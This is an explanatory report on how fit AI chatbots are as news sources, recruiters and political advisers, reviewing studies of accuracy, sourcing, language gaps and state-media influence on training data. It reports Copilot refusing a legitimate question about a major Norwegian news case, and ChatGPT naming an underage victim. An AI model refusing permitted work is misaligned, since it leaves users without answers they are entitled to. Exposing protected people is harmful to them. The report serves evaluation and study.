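# AI assistants as news sources, recruiters and political advisers: safety and fitness for use across countries

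## The three roles, and what fitness for use means

An AI assistant, or chatbot, is a general-purpose conversational system such as ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude. It is built on a large language model, a program that writes by repeatedly predicting what text is likely to come next. People ask these assistants almost any question, including some that used to go to particular professions. In this report, a role is the job that a person or organisation gives the assistant. A commuter who asks what happened today is using it as a news source. A manager who pastes in the résumés of two hundred applicants for one post and asks which of them to interview is using it as a recruiter. A voter who describes their views on rents and pensions and asks whom to vote for is using it as a political adviser.

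Rules and customs govern these jobs when people do them. Newspapers print corrections, employers can be taken to court for discrimination, and a political adviser usually works for a known party or client. These rules differ between countries, but the assistant is largely the same product everywhere.

*Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) reports that 10% of people surveyed use AI chatbots for news each week, up from 7% a year earlier. It is a chapter of the 2026 Digital News Report from the Reuters Institute, a centre for the study of journalism at the University of Oxford, and draws on a YouGov survey of almost 100,000 people in 48 markets. The growth in use came mainly from parts of Asia, Africa and Latin America and from Southern and Eastern Europe. Only 1% of respondents named AI as their main source of news, so for most users it supplements other sources.

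Only 20% of the public trust news from chatbots, but 44% of users do, compared with 17% of everyone else. This gap is weak evidence that the assistants deserve trust, because people who already trust a tool are more likely to start using it, and users who never check its answers have little reason to lose confidence in it. The most common use is asking a follow-up question (42% of users), ahead of getting the latest news (35%). A third ask a chatbot to assess whether a news source is reliable, and the Reuters Institute found that this use ranks high in Hong Kong and Turkey, where press freedom is low. Some people there are using an assistant to help decide which journalists to believe, which is a much more demanding task than summarizing headlines.

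### How an assistant produces an answer

Developers first train a model by hiding words in a very large body of text and adjusting the model until it predicts them well. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2025) calls this self-supervision, because the text supplies both the exercise and the answer. Further training shapes the model to follow instructions and hold a conversation. Neither stage has to involve reporting news or comparing job applicants. The model's ability to attempt those tasks is a by-product of learning so much about language.

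The company that offers the assistant then adds its own instructions, which the user normally does not see. These may set the tone, list subjects to avoid or specify when the model should search. A recruitment-software firm that builds on the same model will write different instructions, and its product may behave quite differently.

Retrieval is an optional next step in which software searches the web or a database for documents, and the model uses them to write its answer. Without retrieval, an assistant has no information about events after its training. An answer based on retrieved documents can still be wrong. In May 2025 the Finnish broadcaster Yle asked ChatGPT who the Pope was, and it named Francis, who had died, although the page it cited correctly named Leo XIV. Yezza, Fletcher and Verckist (2025) record the case in their *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit*, a catalogue of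 errors from a study by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU).

Finally, the model writes the answer one token (a word or fragment of a word) at a time, often with citations. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software picks one at random, weighted by those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. If the text so far is "The minister will" and the model gives "resign" a probability of 46% and "not" 44%, two readers who ask the same question a minute apart may well get opposite stories.

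Answers can still vary when the temperature is set to zero, even though the software should then always take the most likely word. *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) describes the output at this setting as deterministic "at least theoretically". Computers round numbers as they add them up, so the order of addition can change the last digits of a result. Servers process one user's prompt in a batch with other people's, and the make-up of the batch can alter that order. According to *The Token Not Taken* (2026), which follows work at the company Thinking Machines Lab, this batching often explains the variation that users see. When two words are almost equally likely, a tiny difference can change which one is chosen, and everything after that word can then differ. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) cites experiments in which accuracy on the same test moved by double-digit percentages between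 supposedly identical runs.

Engineers can remove this source of variation with specially written code, so whether it remains is mostly a choice about cost and speed. But even a system that always gives the same answer to the same question may answer differently when the user changes a few words. A single trial, good or bad, is therefore poor evidence of how an assistant will behave next time.

### Fitness for use and safety

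An assistant is fit for use in a role if it does that role well enough for particular people, in their country and language, to rely on it. Safety in the narrow sense means refusing harmful requests, such as requests for help building a weapon. An assistant that refuses all such requests can still get the news wrong, for example by naming a Pope who has died as the current one.

An assistant can also be too cautious for the job. A refusal is a response that declines to do what the user asked, whether it comes from the model or a separate filter. The Norwegian broadcaster NRK asked Microsoft's Copilot about the Frosta case, in which a doctor was accused of abusing patients. It was one of the biggest news stories in Norway at the time, but Copilot returned a message that the subject was off-limits. By the narrow standard nothing went wrong, but the assistant was useless as a news source on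 that question. Yezza and colleagues count refusals of legitimate news questions as failures.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a test made of questions that are easy for people, also counts every refusal as an error. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 refused 1.6% of the time on its harmless puzzles. Refusing may be defensible when a voter asks an assistant to name a party, and the test does not settle that question. But refusing has a downside that a safety score alone will not measure.

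Fitness for use also means avoiding harms that arise from ordinary questions. When NRK asked ChatGPT about the charges in a well-known Norwegian family trial, the answer included the name of a young victim whom Norwegian outlets had generally left unnamed because of the victim's age. A filter for dangerous requests would not have caught this, because the request was not dangerous. The answer was unacceptable under a national press code. The related question of cultural safety, whether a response respects the norms and sensitivities of the user's society, needs its own tests.

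### Six tests

Fitness for use has to be broken into separate criteria before anyone can measure it. Yezza and colleagues say a good answer about the news should be accurate, give context, clearly separate opinion from fact, and be properly sourced. These criteria come from journalism. Hiring and political advice need a somewhat wider set of six: accuracy, completeness, consistency, equal treatment, traceable sources, and someone answerable for errors.

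Accuracy covers names, dates, numbers and quotations, and whether the answer faithfully reports the source it cites. A particular hazard is the false premise, an untrue assumption in the user's question. An accurate answer corrects the assumption, but people are not especially good at this either. When Kelly and colleagues asked four people about an event that never happened, three answered with the name of a real treaty.

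Completeness means that the user gets the facts and viewpoints needed to understand the matter, with an honest indication of how certain they are. An answer can mislead by leaving something out even if every sentence in it is accurate. For example, a comparison of parties for a voter might omit one of them, or a résumé summary for a manager might omit a qualification listed on page three.

An assistant is consistent if it gives substantially the same answer when someone repeats a question or words it differently. In the broadcasters' study, Radio-Canada asked ChatGPT whether Donald Trump was starting a trade war, and ChatGPT answered that he had, mainly against Canada and Mexico. In answer to the Belgian broadcaster VRT, Perplexity said the target was mainly the European Union. The contrast is only suggestive, because these were two different products and the study was not designed to test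 the effect of wording. But an assistant that fitted its answers to the reader's presumed nationality could give people in two countries incompatible accounts of the same event.

Equal treatment is a related requirement that applies to people and political parties rather than phrasings. Two applicants with the same record should get the same ranking whatever their names suggest about sex or ethnicity, and an assistant should describe two parties by the same standard. An assistant could be consistent and still fail this requirement by marking down the same group every time.

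Sources are traceable when a user can open them and find the claim there. In the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), evaluators from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries found failures such as links to articles that never existed, nineteen links where the text used three, and an English answer based on a German documentary. Even good links help only the people who open them. Across 27 markets, the Reuters Institute found that 9% of respondents used chatbots for news and 4% said they always or often clicked through to the source. Fewer than half of users therefore say they click through regularly, and they may well overstate how often they do.

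The last test is who checks the assistant's answer and who is responsible for it. Unlike a newspaper article, an assistant's reply reaches the reader without direct oversight by a human editor. In hiring, one company may train the model, another adapt it, a third sell the screening product and an employer use it. Wang and colleagues point out that once someone has adapted a model, nobody can cleanly separate which parts of its behaviour came from whom. They add that the law has generally not held makers of general-purpose tools responsible for later misuse, such as crimes arranged by telephone. They do not think this excuses model developers, who are few and powerful and control what they release. In practice, who is responsible depends on each country's law and the companies' usage policies.

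### Judging a system with no declared purpose

These tests would be fairly easy to apply to a machine built for one job, such as a program that predicts which borrowers will repay a loan. Its developers hold back some past cases during training, then run the program on them and compare its predictions with what happened. Wang and colleagues say this works because the target is obvious, the range of inputs is limited, and another evaluator with the same data can reproduce the result.

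A general-purpose assistant has none of these advantages. Its maker does not declare that it is for ranking nurses in Manila or explaining a Czech referendum, so there is no stated standard to judge it against. Asking for a declaration may not help much. Model cards, the documents in which developers describe their systems, call for "intended use cases", but *A Case for Specialisation in Non-Human Entities* (2025) observes that the answer depends on how narrowly developers describe the use. "Predicting the next word" sounds like a single narrow purpose, but it covers everything an assistant writes. The paper proposes calling a system general when outside users can ask it to perform a large number of tasks, which describes the problem but does not solve it.

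Evaluators usually rely on benchmarks, standard sets of questions meant to measure broad abilities such as reasoning. Wang and colleagues argue that benchmark scores are often only weakly connected to performance in a real job, partly because hidden instructions and later adaptation can change how the same model behaves. They recommend that lawmakers regulate uses and consequences rather than the technology. By the same reasoning, evaluators should judge a particular assistant, set up in a particular way, doing one role in one country and language. This takes more work than producing a single ranking of models, and a good result in one country may not hold in another.

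### High averages and reliable minimums

If such an evaluation produces an average of 97%, whether this is good enough depends on the pattern of errors in the remaining 3%. Kelly and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, have made the most useful measurements of this. Their test has 544 questions in 136 families, each with four close variants of one simple task. They ran every question six times on each of 18 models. The ordinary score is the share of runs that are correct. Their stricter score is the probability that sixteen runs, four on each variant in a family, are all correct.

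If a model answers a question correctly in five runs out of six, its ordinary score is 83%, but the chance that four runs drawn at random from those six are all correct is only one in three. If all four variants in a family behave this way, the family's strict score is one third to the fourth power, or about 1%. The chance of at least one correct answer is still 100%, so a demonstration of what the model can do would look flawless.

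The five best models scored between 96% and 98% on the ordinary measure and averaged 85.8% on the strict one. Modest differences between models also grew on the strict measure. Claude Opus 5.5 trailed the leader, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, by 6.6 percentage points on single tries and by 29.4 points on the strict measure.

Whether errors cluster on particular questions also matters. If Astra's errors had fallen at random, its 97.8% accuracy would have produced sixteen successes in a row about 70% of the time. The actual figure was 92.4%, because Astra failed a few questions nearly every time and got the rest nearly always right. Clustered errors hurt whoever asks those questions, but a tester can find them and warn people, while scattered errors are much harder to catch. Across all the models, each kind accounted for about half of the shortfall.

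None of these percentages transfers directly to news, hiring or elections. Kelly and colleagues chose questions that some model had already got wrong, gave the models no search tools, and traced 73% of wrong answers to misreading images. On families of text-only questions, the nine best models scored between 83% and 97% on the strict measure. But errors still compound over repeated use in these roles. A manager who has an assistant judge two hundred résumés, with a 99% chance of a sound judgement on each, should expect about two bad judgements. If the errors are independent, the chance of having none is roughly 13%. A high average does not lessen the harm to an applicant wrongly turned away or a voter given the wrong polling date.

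Human recruiters and journalists are unreliable too. The people who tried the original question in each family got 90.8% right, and since each had only one attempt, we don't know how they would have done over sixteen. But human mistakes tend to be spread among many people with different weaknesses, while the models' mistakes overlap. On one spatial puzzle, 15 of the 18 models had trouble with the same variant but mostly solved the other three. If the same is true for news or hiring, checking one assistant's answer against another's gives a user less independent confirmation than it appears to.

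## Answering questions about the news: where errors enter

On 9 February 2026, researchers asked OpenAI's GPT-5, in Hindi, what percentage of the world's working merchant sailors are Indian. GPT-5 answered about 10% and cited an English-language shipping site. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026) counted the answer as an error because BBC Hindi had just reported 7%.

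GPT-5 took its number from English-language shipping reports, which put the share at 10–12%. The error occurred somewhere between the question and the page GPT-5 relied on. An assistant goes through roughly six steps to answer a question like this, and it can fail at any of them.

### From question to answer

An assistant first has to read the question and notice what the user takes for granted. The question about sailors contained no error, but the same researchers also asked GPT-5 for the birth name of Jesse Jackson Jr., wrongly stating that he had died at the age of 84. It was his father, the civil-rights leader, who had died. GPT-5 gave the son's name and did not mention that he was alive. In the 2025 EBU and BBC study, Gemini made the opposite mistake and rejected a true premise. When the Finnish broadcaster Yle asked why NASA astronauts had been stuck in space, Gemini replied that they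 hadn't been, and that the user might be thinking of a science-fiction film. Two astronauts had in fact spent nine months on the International Space Station on a mission planned for eight days.

The assistant then turns the question into search terms and looks for pages. It may find nothing useful, or find a page about a similar event. The Portuguese broadcaster RTP asked Copilot who had won the legislative elections, and Copilot described the 2024 vote, although Portugal had voted again the month before. Some publishers also block the software that collects pages for AI companies, so the assistant may be unable to access a good article.

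A search usually returns several pages, and the assistant has to choose which to use. The error in the answer about sailors arose either in this choice or in the search itself. Assistants can also rely on outdated pages or mistake satire for reporting. Copilot told the BBC that a bird flu vaccine trial was under way in Oxford, relying on a BBC article from 2006. When Radio France asked Gemini whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute, Gemini quoted a satirical radio segment as if it were news reporting.

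Once the assistant has found a suitable page, it still has to extract the right fact. ChatGPT told the Belgian broadcaster VRT that climate change had intensified 25 of the 219 extreme weather events analysed in 2024. Scientists had only had enough information to investigate 29 of the 219, and climate change had intensified 25 of those 29, a much larger share. Sometimes the assistant infers a missing detail instead. Suzgun and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Pro when a Canadian town councillor learned that his wife had survived a school shooting. It inferred from the length of the lockdown that he found out at about 15:30, but he had actually waited until after 17:00.

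Assistants also introduce errors when they write the answer. A British union leader said that her members could not afford "savage pay cuts", and Perplexity changed this to "drastic pay reductions" but kept the quotation marks. In the broadcasters' study, 12% of the answers that contained a direct quote had a serious problem with it. Assistants can also leave out a necessary qualification. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks. Several chatbots presented rules from one of the UK's four nations as if they applied in all four.

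Assistants also tend to write with the same confidence whether or not the evidence is good. One explanation, from OpenAI research that the EBU cites, is that the tests developers use to train and compare models give more credit for a lucky guess than for "I don't know". In the EBU's own study, assistants refused only 0.5% of questions, down from 3% in an earlier BBC round.

Finally, errors can enter when an assistant cites its sources. It may link to a page that does not contain the claim, or credit an outlet without linking to it. Perplexity found nothing about Musk's gesture on the website of the Georgian broadcaster GPB, and concluded that, according to GPB, Musk had not given a Nazi salute. Journalists in the study said that checking a single answer thoroughly could take several hours.

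### A two-week test in six languages

Suzgun and colleagues, most of them at Stanford University, ran the largest test so far of how often these steps succeed on breaking news. Every day from 9 to 22 February 2026, they collected the top articles from six regional BBC services: US and Canada, Afrique (in French), Arabic, Hindi, Russian and Turkish. Local journalists write for these services, so the articles are not translated from English. Each day, Gemini 3 Flash used the articles to write 25 multiple-choice questions per service, in that service's language, about details such as a figure, a place or a quotation. Each question had five options, and the wrong ones were plausible and close to the correct answer.

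The researchers put all 2,100 questions to six chatbots with web search switched on, which produced 12,600 answers. They also gave four of the models a smaller set of English questions with a false premise.

| Model | All six services | US and Canada | Hindi | False premises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 95.6% | 96.6% | 90.0% | not tested |
| Grok 4 | 95.0% | 96.9% | 86.0% | 70% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 93.7% | 96.0% | 88.0% | 55% |
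| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 90.4% | 95.7% | 82.0% | 46% |
| GPT-5 | 85.0% | 88.6% | 75.4% | 19% |
| GPT-4o mini | 69.0% | 74.3% | 54.6% | not tested |

Four of these models scored above 90% overall on questions about news that was only hours old. On RealTimeQA, an older test based on weekly news quizzes, the best systems with search scored about 60% in 2022 and just over 80% by 2024. The comparison is loose because the questions differ.

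Real users do not supply five possible answers. To see how much the options helped, the researchers ran one day's questions from April with and without them. Across 850 pairs of answers, accuracy fell from 87% with the options to about 71% without them. The drop was 11 percentage points for Gemini 3 Pro, 13 for Grok 4 and 22 for GPT-4o mini, though the ranking of the models stayed the same. The 71% figure is probably closer to what users would experience, but it may still be too high because the questions were precisely worded and stated the date.

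Switching off web search reduced accuracy much more. On the US and Canada questions, accuracy fell from 89–97% to 51–61%, where random guessing would give 20%. Grok 4 went from less than one mistake per 25 daily questions to about twelve, so its high score depended heavily on web search.

Three AI judges then sorted the 1,497 wrong answers by cause. In 38.8% of them the model had found nothing relevant enough, and in 32.7% it had relied on a source that covered the same subject but gave different details. These retrieval problems account for over 70% of the errors, while only 3.3% came from misreading the right page. Suzgun and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck is retrieval, not reasoning, but this separates the two somewhat too sharply. As they acknowledge, the model writes the search terms and chooses among the results, so a poor search can be a failure of reasoning. The judges were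 unanimous on only 54.5% of the errors, so the exact percentages are less reliable than the overall pattern.

Some of the "errors" are also disagreements between sources. The BBC put the audience for the 2026 Super Bowl half-time show at 125 million. Gemini 3 Pro chose 135 million, a number it had found in several outlets, and was marked wrong. It had also found ratings data that gave 124.9 million for the game and 128.2 million for the show, but 128.2 million was not among the options. In another case the BBC gave a television drama an average of about six million viewers, while Grok 4 calculated 4.95 million from the figures for each season. The scoring was literal, so Grok 4's answer was marked wrong. Nobody has counted how many errors are of this kind, but they probably make the models look somewhat worse than they are.

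Using BBC articles makes the test easier than using a small local newspaper would, because they are prominent on the web and other outlets often carry the same facts. But the BBC tells AI companies not to collect its pages, which puts companies that obey at a disadvantage. Grok 4 cited the BBC in 28.5% of its answers, GPT-5 in 0.2% and Claude in none. Grok's lead in the scores may partly reflect a more permissive attitude to collecting pages, but this can't fully explain it, because Claude scored 90.4% without citing the BBC.

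Suzgun and colleagues list other limits. They had no human readers answer the same questions for comparison. Gemini 3 Flash wrote the questions and also came first, although they estimate that writing them gave it an advantage of at most about one point. The study covered only two weeks, a short period for products that companies update constantly.

### The Hindi gap

Every model did worst in Hindi, where average accuracy was 79%, against 89–91% in the other five languages. GPT-4o mini lowers the Hindi average, but the gap remains without it. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026), a summary by two of the researchers, puts the error rate of the other five models at about 16% in Hindi and 5–8% elsewhere. Accuracy in French, Arabic, Russian and Turkish was within 2.4 points of English, so the Hindi gap does not reflect a general weakness in languages other than English.

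The researchers think these errors occur because searches lead the models to English pages with different facts, as happened with the sailors, even though the models understand Hindi well enough. For questions in Hindi, the models cited English Wikipedia more often than any other website, including Hindi news outlets. Models from all four companies also tended to make similar wrong substitutions, which suggests they share a weakness in searching Hindi pages.

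The Wikipedia finding is weaker evidence than it first appears, because the assistants also relied on English sources for Russian news and accuracy there was still 90%. English Wikipedia received 3.1% of the citations for Hindi questions, against 2.2% for Aaj Tak, the leading outlet that publishes mainly in Hindi. For Russian news, English Wikipedia and the *Guardian* together received 5.4%, against 2.2% for the most-cited Russian outlet. Using English sources is evidently not enough to produce a gap like the one in Hindi. It presumably matters whether English-language media have covered the story at all. BBC Hindi publishes many local, transport and education stories, on which the models did worse in every region, and some of the Hindi failures concerned incidents in single villages. The mix of topics accounts for part of the gap, but Hindi still trailed when, for example, only education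 stories were compared.

Comparing scores with and without web search gives stronger evidence. With search switched off, GPT-5 answered about 60% of the Hindi questions correctly, close to its score in English. Switching search on added 31 points in English but only 15 in Hindi. We would expect this pattern if the model understands Hindi well but search works less well in Hindi.

All the queries came from servers in the United States, and search engines adjust their results to the user's location. Someone in Delhi might see more Hindi pages and get better answers. Repeating the test from India would show whether this is so, and should be fairly cheap.

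### Questions with a false premise

Each false-premise question changed one detail of a real story. In one, the researchers asked what percentage of the Project 2025 policy programme the White House had carried out "according to the Heritage Foundation". But the figure in the BBC article, 53%, came from the Center for Progressive Reform. The right answer was a sixth option, which let the model reject the question.

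The four models scored between 88% and 96% on ordinary questions from the same service, but between 19% and 70% on questions with altered details. GPT-5 scored 19%, barely above the 17% expected from random guessing, and accepted the false premise 64% of the time. Gemini 3 Pro, which was the best at detecting false premises, still accepted 20% of them.

Noticing a false premise and choosing the right option turned out to be different skills. Claude flagged the false premise in 78% of cases but picked the right option in only 46%, while Grok 4 flagged 59% and got 70% right. Claude's behaviour may be more helpful to a real user, because someone who reads the explanation learns that the question is suspect, and a multiple-choice score doesn't measure that. Each model answered just 100 questions, all in English and from four days, and the researchers had deliberately altered them. Suzgun and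 colleagues treat the results as suggestive, not as an estimate of everyday failure rates. But people do misremember who said what, and a test made only of well-formed questions would miss this weakness.

### The broadcasters' study

The EBU's study used a broader test, which was whether a journalist would consider the whole answer acceptable. In May and June 2025, the 22 broadcasters, working in 14 languages, put the same 30 questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. The questions came from what audiences search for, such as "How did Trump calculate the tariffs?", and the organisers did not choose them to be difficult. Then 271 journalists rated 2,709 answers for accuracy, sourcing, context, the separation of opinion from fact, and editorializing (adding a value judgement not in the source). They called an issue significant if it materially affected the answer,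 for example an inaccuracy that could mislead a reader.

By this standard, 45% of answers had at least one significant issue. Sourcing was the most common problem, at 31%, followed by accuracy at 20% and missing context at 14%. Including minor issues, 81% of answers had some fault. Assistants did badly on fast-moving stories. Excluding sourcing issues, 48% of answers about whether Trump was starting a trade war had a significant issue, compared with 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup.

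Gemini accounts for much of the overall rate of significant issues. It had a significant issue in 76% of its answers, mostly because of sourcing, while the other three assistants ranged from 30% to 37%. Without Gemini, the overall rate would be about 34%, and the rate for sourcing issues would fall from 31% to about 18%. The rates for accuracy issues were almost the same across all four, between 18% and 22%.

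The test's design may have contributed to Gemini's result. Each prompt began by asking the assistant to use the broadcaster's own material where possible. Gemini often used phrases such as "according to RTVE" (the Spanish broadcaster) without linking to RTVE, and the EBU suspects that the instruction prompted this. The assistants also had an advantage in the test, because broadcasters that normally block AI companies from their websites removed the blocks while it ran.

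The broadcasters also had a stake in the outcome, because they compete with these assistants for audiences and were asking for regulation. Hiding the products' names from the journalists prevented them from favouring one assistant over another, but not from being strict with all four.

The share of answers with a significant issue ranged from 26% to 67% between broadcasters. The EBU warns against reading this as a ranking of languages. Each set contained only about 120 answers, so chance alone could easily move a result by nine points in either direction. That is too little to explain the whole range, but some newsrooms may also have marked more harshly than others. Assistants were less likely to leave out links altogether when they answered in English, and this finding is firmer because counting links requires no judgement. GPB also observed a pattern similar to the one in Hindi, with most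 answers to its Georgian questions relying on English-language summaries even though the prompt had asked for GPB's own reporting.

The only comparison over time comes from the BBC, which had run a similar test in December 2024. Between the BBC's two rounds, about six months apart, the share of answers with a significant issue fell from 51% to 37%, although the first round used paid versions of some assistants and the second used free ones. Serious inaccuracies fell less, from 31% to 25%. The EBU study remains the standard reference. Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media*, published in July 2026, still gives the study's 45% as the current figure, more than a year after the broadcasters collected the answers.

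### Links that do not support the answer

Sourcing errors are a long-standing problem. In a test by the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University, AI search tools were wrong over 60% of the time when they cited news (Nolan, 2025, *AI search engines are confidently wrong more than half the time*).

More recent work has examined AI Overviews, the summaries that Google shows above its search results. They reach over two billion people, some of whom may not realize that AI wrote the text. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026), a study from Washington University in St. Louis, found that about one in nine claims lacked support in the cited source. Oumi, an AI company, counted Overviews rather than individual claims and reported that about half contained unsupported facts.

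These two results are compatible because one is based on individual claims and the other on whole answers. If an Overview makes six claims, each with an independent one-in-nine chance of lacking support, the chance that all six are supported is (8/9)^6, or 49%. About half of such answers would therefore contain at least one unsupported claim.

An unsupported claim can still be true. Oumi found that Google's AI Overviews were accurate about nine times out of ten. According to The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds*, answers became more accurate when Google moved from Gemini 2 to Gemini 3, but the share of correct answers that the linked pages did not fully support rose from 37% to 56%. TechRepublic's *Google AI Overviews* reports Google's objection that the benchmark Oumi used, which OpenAI had developed, contains errors. That is a fair criticism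 of the accuracy figure, but it has less force against the finding about links, because anyone can compare a sentence with the page it cites without using the benchmark's answers.

These results apply to news only indirectly. When the EBU was planning its study, Google often showed no Overview for questions about current events.

### Why the headline rates differ

Forum AI, a company that evaluates AI systems, released *Introducing NewsBench* in May 2026. It put 3,136 prompts to ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok and collected 12,542 answers. Former officials, economists and journalists defined what a good answer looks like, and the company adjusted AI judges until they agreed with these experts 86% of the time. The judges found fault with 90% of answers to questions about the coming US midterm elections.

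That figure combines factual errors, political lean and poor choice of sources, including foreign state media. Bloomberg's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that just under 36% of the election answers contained a factual error. Across all subjects the rate was about 30%. Some errors were small, such as a share price off by a few dollars. Others were larger, as when Gemini told a user that health insurance premiums in Arkansas were rising by 65–67%, when the approved average increase was about 22%.

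| Study | Date of test | Judged by | What counted as a failure | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suzgun and colleagues, with options | February 2026 | Answer key | Wrong option | 12% |
| Suzgun and colleagues, without options | April 2026 | AI judges | Answer did not match the article | 29–30% |
| EBU, accuracy only | May–June 2025 | Journalists | Significant inaccuracy | 20% |
| EBU, all criteria | May–June 2025 | Journalists | Any significant issue | 45% |
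| Forum AI, accuracy only | Early 2026 | AI judges | At least one factual error | 30% |
| Forum AI, elections | Early 2026 | AI judges | Error, lean or poor source | 90% |

The studies appear to conflict mostly because they count different things. Counting only factual errors in open-ended answers narrows the range of reported rates from 12–90% to 20–30%. This agreement is partly luck, because the thresholds differ. Forum AI counted any verifiable error, while the EBU's 20% covers only serious ones. Including the minor inaccuracies that the journalists recorded would raise the EBU's rate to about half of all answers.

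Longer answers are also more likely to fail. A multiple-choice question tests one fact, while an answer of several paragraphs may contain twenty, and a single mistake is enough to fail the whole answer. An assistant that writes more can therefore score much lower than one that is equally reliable sentence by sentence.

The age of the models is harder to allow for, because no study has put the same questions to older and newer models and graded them in the same way. The EBU tested GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, while Suzgun and colleagues tested their successors. The BBC's two rounds and the older quiz results suggest real improvement, and the companies have since replaced most of the models these studies tested. Today's error rates are therefore probably lower, at least for well-formed questions in widely used languages. But a better model alone does not give an assistant access to a blocked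 website or add Hindi articles to a search index.

The studies differ on which assistant is best. Forum AI found factual errors in 9% of ChatGPT's answers and 43% of Grok's, but in the test by Suzgun and colleagues, Grok 4 made a third as many errors as GPT-5. Forum AI used a later OpenAI model, and Grok may have benefited from its access to the BBC in Suzgun and colleagues' test, but nobody has shown that these differences explain why the results were reversed. Forum AI's judges disagreed with its experts one time in seven, more often than they found an error in ChatGPT's answers.

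## State-controlled media, propaganda and the language of the question

Chinese state media spread a false story that millions of Taiwanese had signed an online petition to impeach their president, Lai Ching-te. When NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, asked the French company Mistral's assistant about the petition in English, it replied that there was no credible evidence of one. When asked in Mandarin, the same assistant answered yes and cited Xinhua, China's state news agency. *Chinese State-Sponsored Content Dominates the Mandarin Media Ecosystem* (Lin and Blachez, 2026) reports both answers.

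A government's version of events can get into an assistant's answer in two ways. The assistant may retrieve a page from a state outlet when the user asks the question, as Mistral's did, or the model may have learned the government's wording in training, from pages its developers collected months or years earlier. Users can see when an answer cites Xinhua, but nothing marks a phrase that the model learned in training. A company can quickly stop its search tool from opening a particular website, but removing something a model has already learned is much harder and can damage the model.

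### State media in the training data

Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, examined how state media influences models through their training data. The paper reports six linked studies, five of them on China. The Chinese government sends newspapers scripts to print, which makes its wording unusually easy to trace. The researchers gathered about 530,000 newspaper articles that earlier work had linked to such scripts, and almost 199,000 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political thought. They call this material state-coordinated media.

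The researchers first looked for wording from state-coordinated articles in CulturaX, a public training dataset built from archived web pages, with about 189 million documents in Chinese. A document counted as a match if it shared enough five-word sequences with one of the articles. Two research assistants checked sample pairs just above the threshold and judged that 86% and 95% of them involved copying. About 3.1 million of the Chinese documents matched, or 1.64%. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share ranged from about 3% to 24%, depending on the keyword. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so a developer who excluded those sites would still keep most of the matching material.

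Waight and colleagues describe 1.64% as about 41 times the share of documents from Chinese-language Wikipedia, and they repeat the number in *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*, their Good Authority article for general readers. But this compares copied wording anywhere on the web with pages on Wikipedia's own site. In a fairer comparison, the researchers searched for copied Wikipedia text in the same way and still found a large difference, with 12 times as many matches for state-coordinated media as for Wikipedia.

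Outsiders cannot inspect what OpenAI or Anthropic trained on, so the second study tested what their models had memorized. The researchers gave five models the first ten words of 20-word phrases typical of state-coordinated media and checked whether they completed them. The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases nearly word for word, at least as often as they completed common phrases from the rest of the Chinese web. Models mostly memorize text they have seen many times, so this is good evidence that the material was in the training data. It does not show that the material changed the models' answers about politics.

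Newer models complete more of the phrases, according to *Memorization Evidence*, a page on the researchers' companion website that covers ten models from 2026. Some of the increase may come from a change in method. The researchers allowed the newer models longer replies than the older ones and told only the newer models to continue the text without commenting on it.

### Training a model on scripted news

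To test whether such text changes a model's answers, Waight and colleagues further trained Llama 2, a small model from Meta whose original training data contained very little Chinese. They trained one version on government-scripted news, another on unscripted news from state-controlled outlets, matched for topic and date, and a third on ordinary Chinese web pages. They then asked each version 144 questions about China in Chinese, and used GPT-4o to judge whether that version's answers were more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's.

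After training on only 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave the more favourable answer almost 80% of the time. Asked whether China was an autocracy, the original model answered yes. After training on 64,000 scripted articles, it answered that China was a democratic country whose socialist system reflected "people's democracy". The version trained on unscripted news described the system as a hybrid, and the version trained on ordinary web pages still described China as autocratic.

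This experiment is the strongest evidence in the paper, because the researchers controlled what each version of the model was trained on. But all three sets of documents moved the answers in the government's favour, so part of the shift came from Chinese text in general. The experiment probably also exaggerates the effect of scripted news, because the news came last in training, and recent training text tends to have more influence. Commercial models are trained on the same articles scattered among a vast amount of other text, and their developers then train them further in ways that outsiders can't see.

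The effect was strongest in Chinese. It also appeared in English, in Japanese and, more weakly, in Korean; the last two share some tokens with Chinese. The difference between languages suggested a way to test commercial models from the outside. If Chinese state media has influenced them, they should describe China's government more favourably in Chinese than in English.

### The same question in Chinese and English

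The researchers put political questions to GPT-3.5 in both languages and had nine research assistants compare the answers, which were translated to hide their original language. When the questions were about China, the research assistants judged the answer to the Chinese-language question more favourable 75.3% of the time. For other subjects, they did so 52.8% of the time, about what guessing would produce.

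With AI models as judges, the figure for China was 72.6% for GPT-3.5 and 84.0% for the larger GPT-4o. It was 68.8% for Claude Sonnet and 88.2% for the larger Claude Opus. The pattern also held for real users' questions about Xi Jinping or the Communist Party, taken from ChatGPT logs and two Chinese question-and-answer sites.

These percentages measure how often one answer was more favourable, not by how much. A model could score 75% through many slight differences in tone. The percentages also don't show which answer was more accurate, since English-language writing about China has its own slant. And people who write in Chinese may think better of China than people who write in English, even without government scripts. The Llama experiment partly addresses this objection, because scripted news had a larger effect than the other Chinese text. But it can't fully separate government influence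 from public opinion, because censorship also affects what ordinary people publish.

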